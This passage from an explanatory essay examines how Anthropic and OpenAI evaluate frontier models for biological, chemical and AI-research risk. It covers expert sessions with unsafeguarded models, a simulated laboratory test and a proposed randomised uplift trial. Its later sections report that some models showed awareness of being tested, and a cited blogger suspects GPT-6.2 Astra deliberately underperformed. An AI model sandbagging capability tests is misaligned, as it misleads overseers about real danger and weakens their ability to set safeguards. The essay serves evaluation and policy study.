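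The number of experts matters because some may find uses for a model that others miss. Suppose one specialist in five would discover a particular dangerous capability. Three specialists chosen at random would all miss it 51% of the time, and ten would all miss it 11% of the time.

The reviewers also suspected that Mythos 5.1 could have done better on the RNA test with a larger budget. Its budget of a million tokens would cost $50 at the public version's price. The reviewers put a specialist's pay at $150 to $250 an hour, so two to three hours of a human participant's time would cost $300 to $750. An attacker who could replace a rare specialist with the model would surely spend more than $50.

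Their strongest complaint was that Anthropic had disclosed no independent check of its conclusions on chemical and biological weapons, although it had let outsiders examine a similar version of the model for other risks. Such checks are particularly important when conclusions rest on expert opinion. Other researchers can give the model the same exam and compare the scores, but they can't easily repeat an expert's private session with a model without its safeguards.

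By November, Anthropic had a more structured exercise for the next model, Claude Mythos 5.2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the results. In a scenario about bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they couldn't have completed the task within 16 hours without the model. In a scenario about rare earths, a group of metals, 14 of 16 said the same.

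Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' reports without Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for reports written with Claude Opus 5.5. If 16 hours counts as two working days, Mythos 5.2 made the work about seven and a half times as fast. But no report for any model has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mythos 5.2 also exaggerated the novelty of ideas that were minor variations on existing work.

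The low feasibility scores are a good reason to think the model lacks CB-2 capabilities, because a team that produces an unworkable plan in two days instead of 15 is still far from a new weapon. The scores would be stronger evidence if Anthropic had said what score would change its mind. thezvi agrees that the model lacks these capabilities, but also asks what score would change Anthropic's conclusion and doubts that this method will reveal a dangerous model in advance.

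Expert opinions are relevant evidence because CB-2 depends on strategic judgement, and experts can notice a poor strategic decision that an automatic marking scheme would miss. But experts can also be badly wrong, as the virologists were about the laboratory trial, and a model may not show them everything it can do. Help Net Security reports that suspicions of being tested appeared more often in the output of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 than in that of any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the two models' behaviour in real use harder to predict, but it doesn't mean that they held back.

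Anthropic once used a set of research tasks to rule out a dangerous ability to speed up AI research, but Opus 5 exceeds the thresholds for top human performance on all but two of them. Anthropic says the set therefore no longer provides evidence that the model is below its risk threshold. It now relies mainly on its staff's experience that the model isn't close to replacing them. It also uses internal measures, which did not show that AI had doubled the pace of Anthropic's progress.

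For Mythos 5.2, thezvi disputes Anthropic's conclusion on AI research. He cites METR's estimate that AI was making research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly up to three times. That estimate was for a different internal model with fairly similar abilities, so it isn't conclusive. Outsiders can still compare it with Anthropic's judgement, while they have no such estimate for CB-2.

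### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI makes a similar concession by treating GPT-6.2 Astra as High in biology and arguing only that the model falls short of "Critical", the level above. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a separate section for each level's tests and another for "additional informational assessments".

A Critical rating affects a model's development as well as its release. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026), OpenAI's rules require safeguards while it is still developing such a model. The rules also call for OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. A mistaken rating could therefore halt development unnecessarily or let OpenAI develop a dangerous model without those safeguards.

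thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that Astra's scores on the High tests were slightly lower than its predecessor's, while its scores on the Critical tests showed a small overall improvement. The small drop on the High tests makes little difference, since OpenAI has already conceded that level. The argument depends on the Critical tests and whatever other evidence OpenAI has about dangerous research.

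Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes several of the newer tests. In Bio-Probe, a model estimates how likely an experiment is to support a hypothesis. The test uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics, so the model can't rely on memory. With only 21 results, a model that was right 70% of the time could easily score anywhere from about 50% to 90% if predictions were simply counted as right or wrong. EUREKA-Bench tests whether a model can invent a method for making predictions in computational biology, and scores the method's accuracy and originality separately.

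The most realistic new test is a simulated laboratory built by Sequitur Research. Astra had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms and design experiments to check the results, which would take several weeks in a real laboratory. The model had to operate instruments, handle samples, recover from mistakes and interpret data, with no further guidance after it started. The simulated laboratory was advanced and well resourced, so the test didn't include the problems a poorly equipped attacker would have.

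OpenAI hasn't yet set even a provisional threshold for this test. Sequitur found large improvements, according to thezvi, but without a threshold nobody can say whether they were large enough to matter. A test like this can still measure how quickly models are improving, but OpenAI can't use it to argue that Astra is below Critical until it decides which scores count as failing.

OpenAI also asked two leading experts in pandemic science to try to get ideas for new biological threats from a version of Astra without safeguards. The experts used short, open-ended prompts to imitate someone without specialised knowledge looking for an idea to pursue. They concluded that the model struggled to combine known concepts into creative or new threats. OpenAI kept the details secret, which seems right, but outsiders therefore have to trust the opinion of two people. Prompts like these also don't show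 how much a specialist could get by pressing the model harder.

These results don't agree very well. Sequitur saw large gains, scores on OpenAI's own tests changed only slightly, and SecureBio found some better scores and some worse ones. thezvi suspects that Astra realised it was in a test and did less than its best. OpenAI found more signs of such awareness in this model than in GPT-6 Astra, and thezvi also sees possible signs of underperformance in its answers to SecureBio. But a model that was generally holding back would presumably have done so in Sequitur's simulation too. The tests also measure different skills, and small changes in either direction could be due to chance.

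thezvi doubts that Astra deserves a Critical rating in biology, but isn't confident that it doesn't. OpenAI is preparing for a model that does, and is developing four scenarios to study the threats and safeguards in more detail.

OpenAI (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach Critical in hacking, the highest level it has to test for. GPT-6.1 Terra, a much cheaper model that OpenAI offers to paying ChatGPT users, has since reached Critical too, and it has the protections that OpenAI built for Astra. OpenAI can no longer defend these releases by saying that a model falls short of the next threshold. Its case depends on the safeguards and on who gets access to the models' full abilities.

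### Working back from an ideal test

Luca Righetti, a senior author of Active Site's laboratory trial, foresaw much of this when models were still bad at troubleshooting experiments. In a post for the blog Planned Obsolescence, he worried that companies would keep making tests harder until models matched experts on every available test, and that decision-makers would still think the evidence too weak to justify costly precautions.

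Models passed many of the tests, but Anthropic and OpenAI added safeguards without waiting for proof of danger. The worry that companies will wait for proof applies more to expensive measures, such as pausing development.

Righetti proposes starting with a test that would convince people, then working back to something practical. His ideal is a large randomised trial in which people without expertise try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish. Half would have an AI model, and half would have only the internet. Each participant would get $50,000, about three months and access to a secure laboratory set up like a garage lab. They would have to find a procedure, buy the equipment, get past suppliers' checks on customers and learn the manual skills by themselves. Anyone who succeeded would receive a large reward.

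Such a trial would include much of what Active Site's left out, but it would be expensive. With 153 participants, as in Active Site's trial, the allowances alone would come to $7.65 million, about four times the total cost of that trial. Righetti accepts that the ideal trial may be impractical or unethical. He suggests that an expert could supervise the work and a trusted team working with the police could do especially dangerous steps separately.

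Righetti's proposal addresses the biggest weakness of adding harder tests one at a time: a pass often leads only to another test. If companies, governments and experts agreed beforehand that a certain result would justify strict precautions, a company would find it harder to explain that result away. But they might not agree on what that result should be. Righetti asks whether success by 5% of the participants would be frightening enough, or whether it should take 50%.

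Because the margin is so small, the trial would be much better at showing that a model is dangerous than at showing that it isn't. Easier tests would still be more useful for weaker models, and far cheaper to run on every release.

The proposal also concerns amateurs, and Anthropic and OpenAI have already conceded that their models may help amateurs. The ideal trial could show whether that concession was necessary, and therefore whether the safeguards justify the burden they place on legitimate biologists. It wouldn't show whether a model could replace a world-leading specialist.

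Nobody seems to have described an equivalent test for CB-2. It might give some well-resourced teams a model and similar teams a leading specialist, then compare their work on a research project with a harmless goal. The project would have to last months and end with laboratory results, because the difficulties Anthropic's experts noticed get worse as a project goes on. The exercise for Mythos 5.2 lasted 16 hours and ended with a written report, so it left out most of such a project.

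Designing the full test would force a developer to say what evidence would persuade it that a model had crossed the threshold, even if nobody ran the test. Anthropic had set pass marks for its RNA and viral-shell tests, but when Opus 5 passed them, the company turned to other evidence. It could have decided in advance that a pass would require a trial with experts, or the same biological safeguards as Fable, until it had better evidence that the model was less dangerous.
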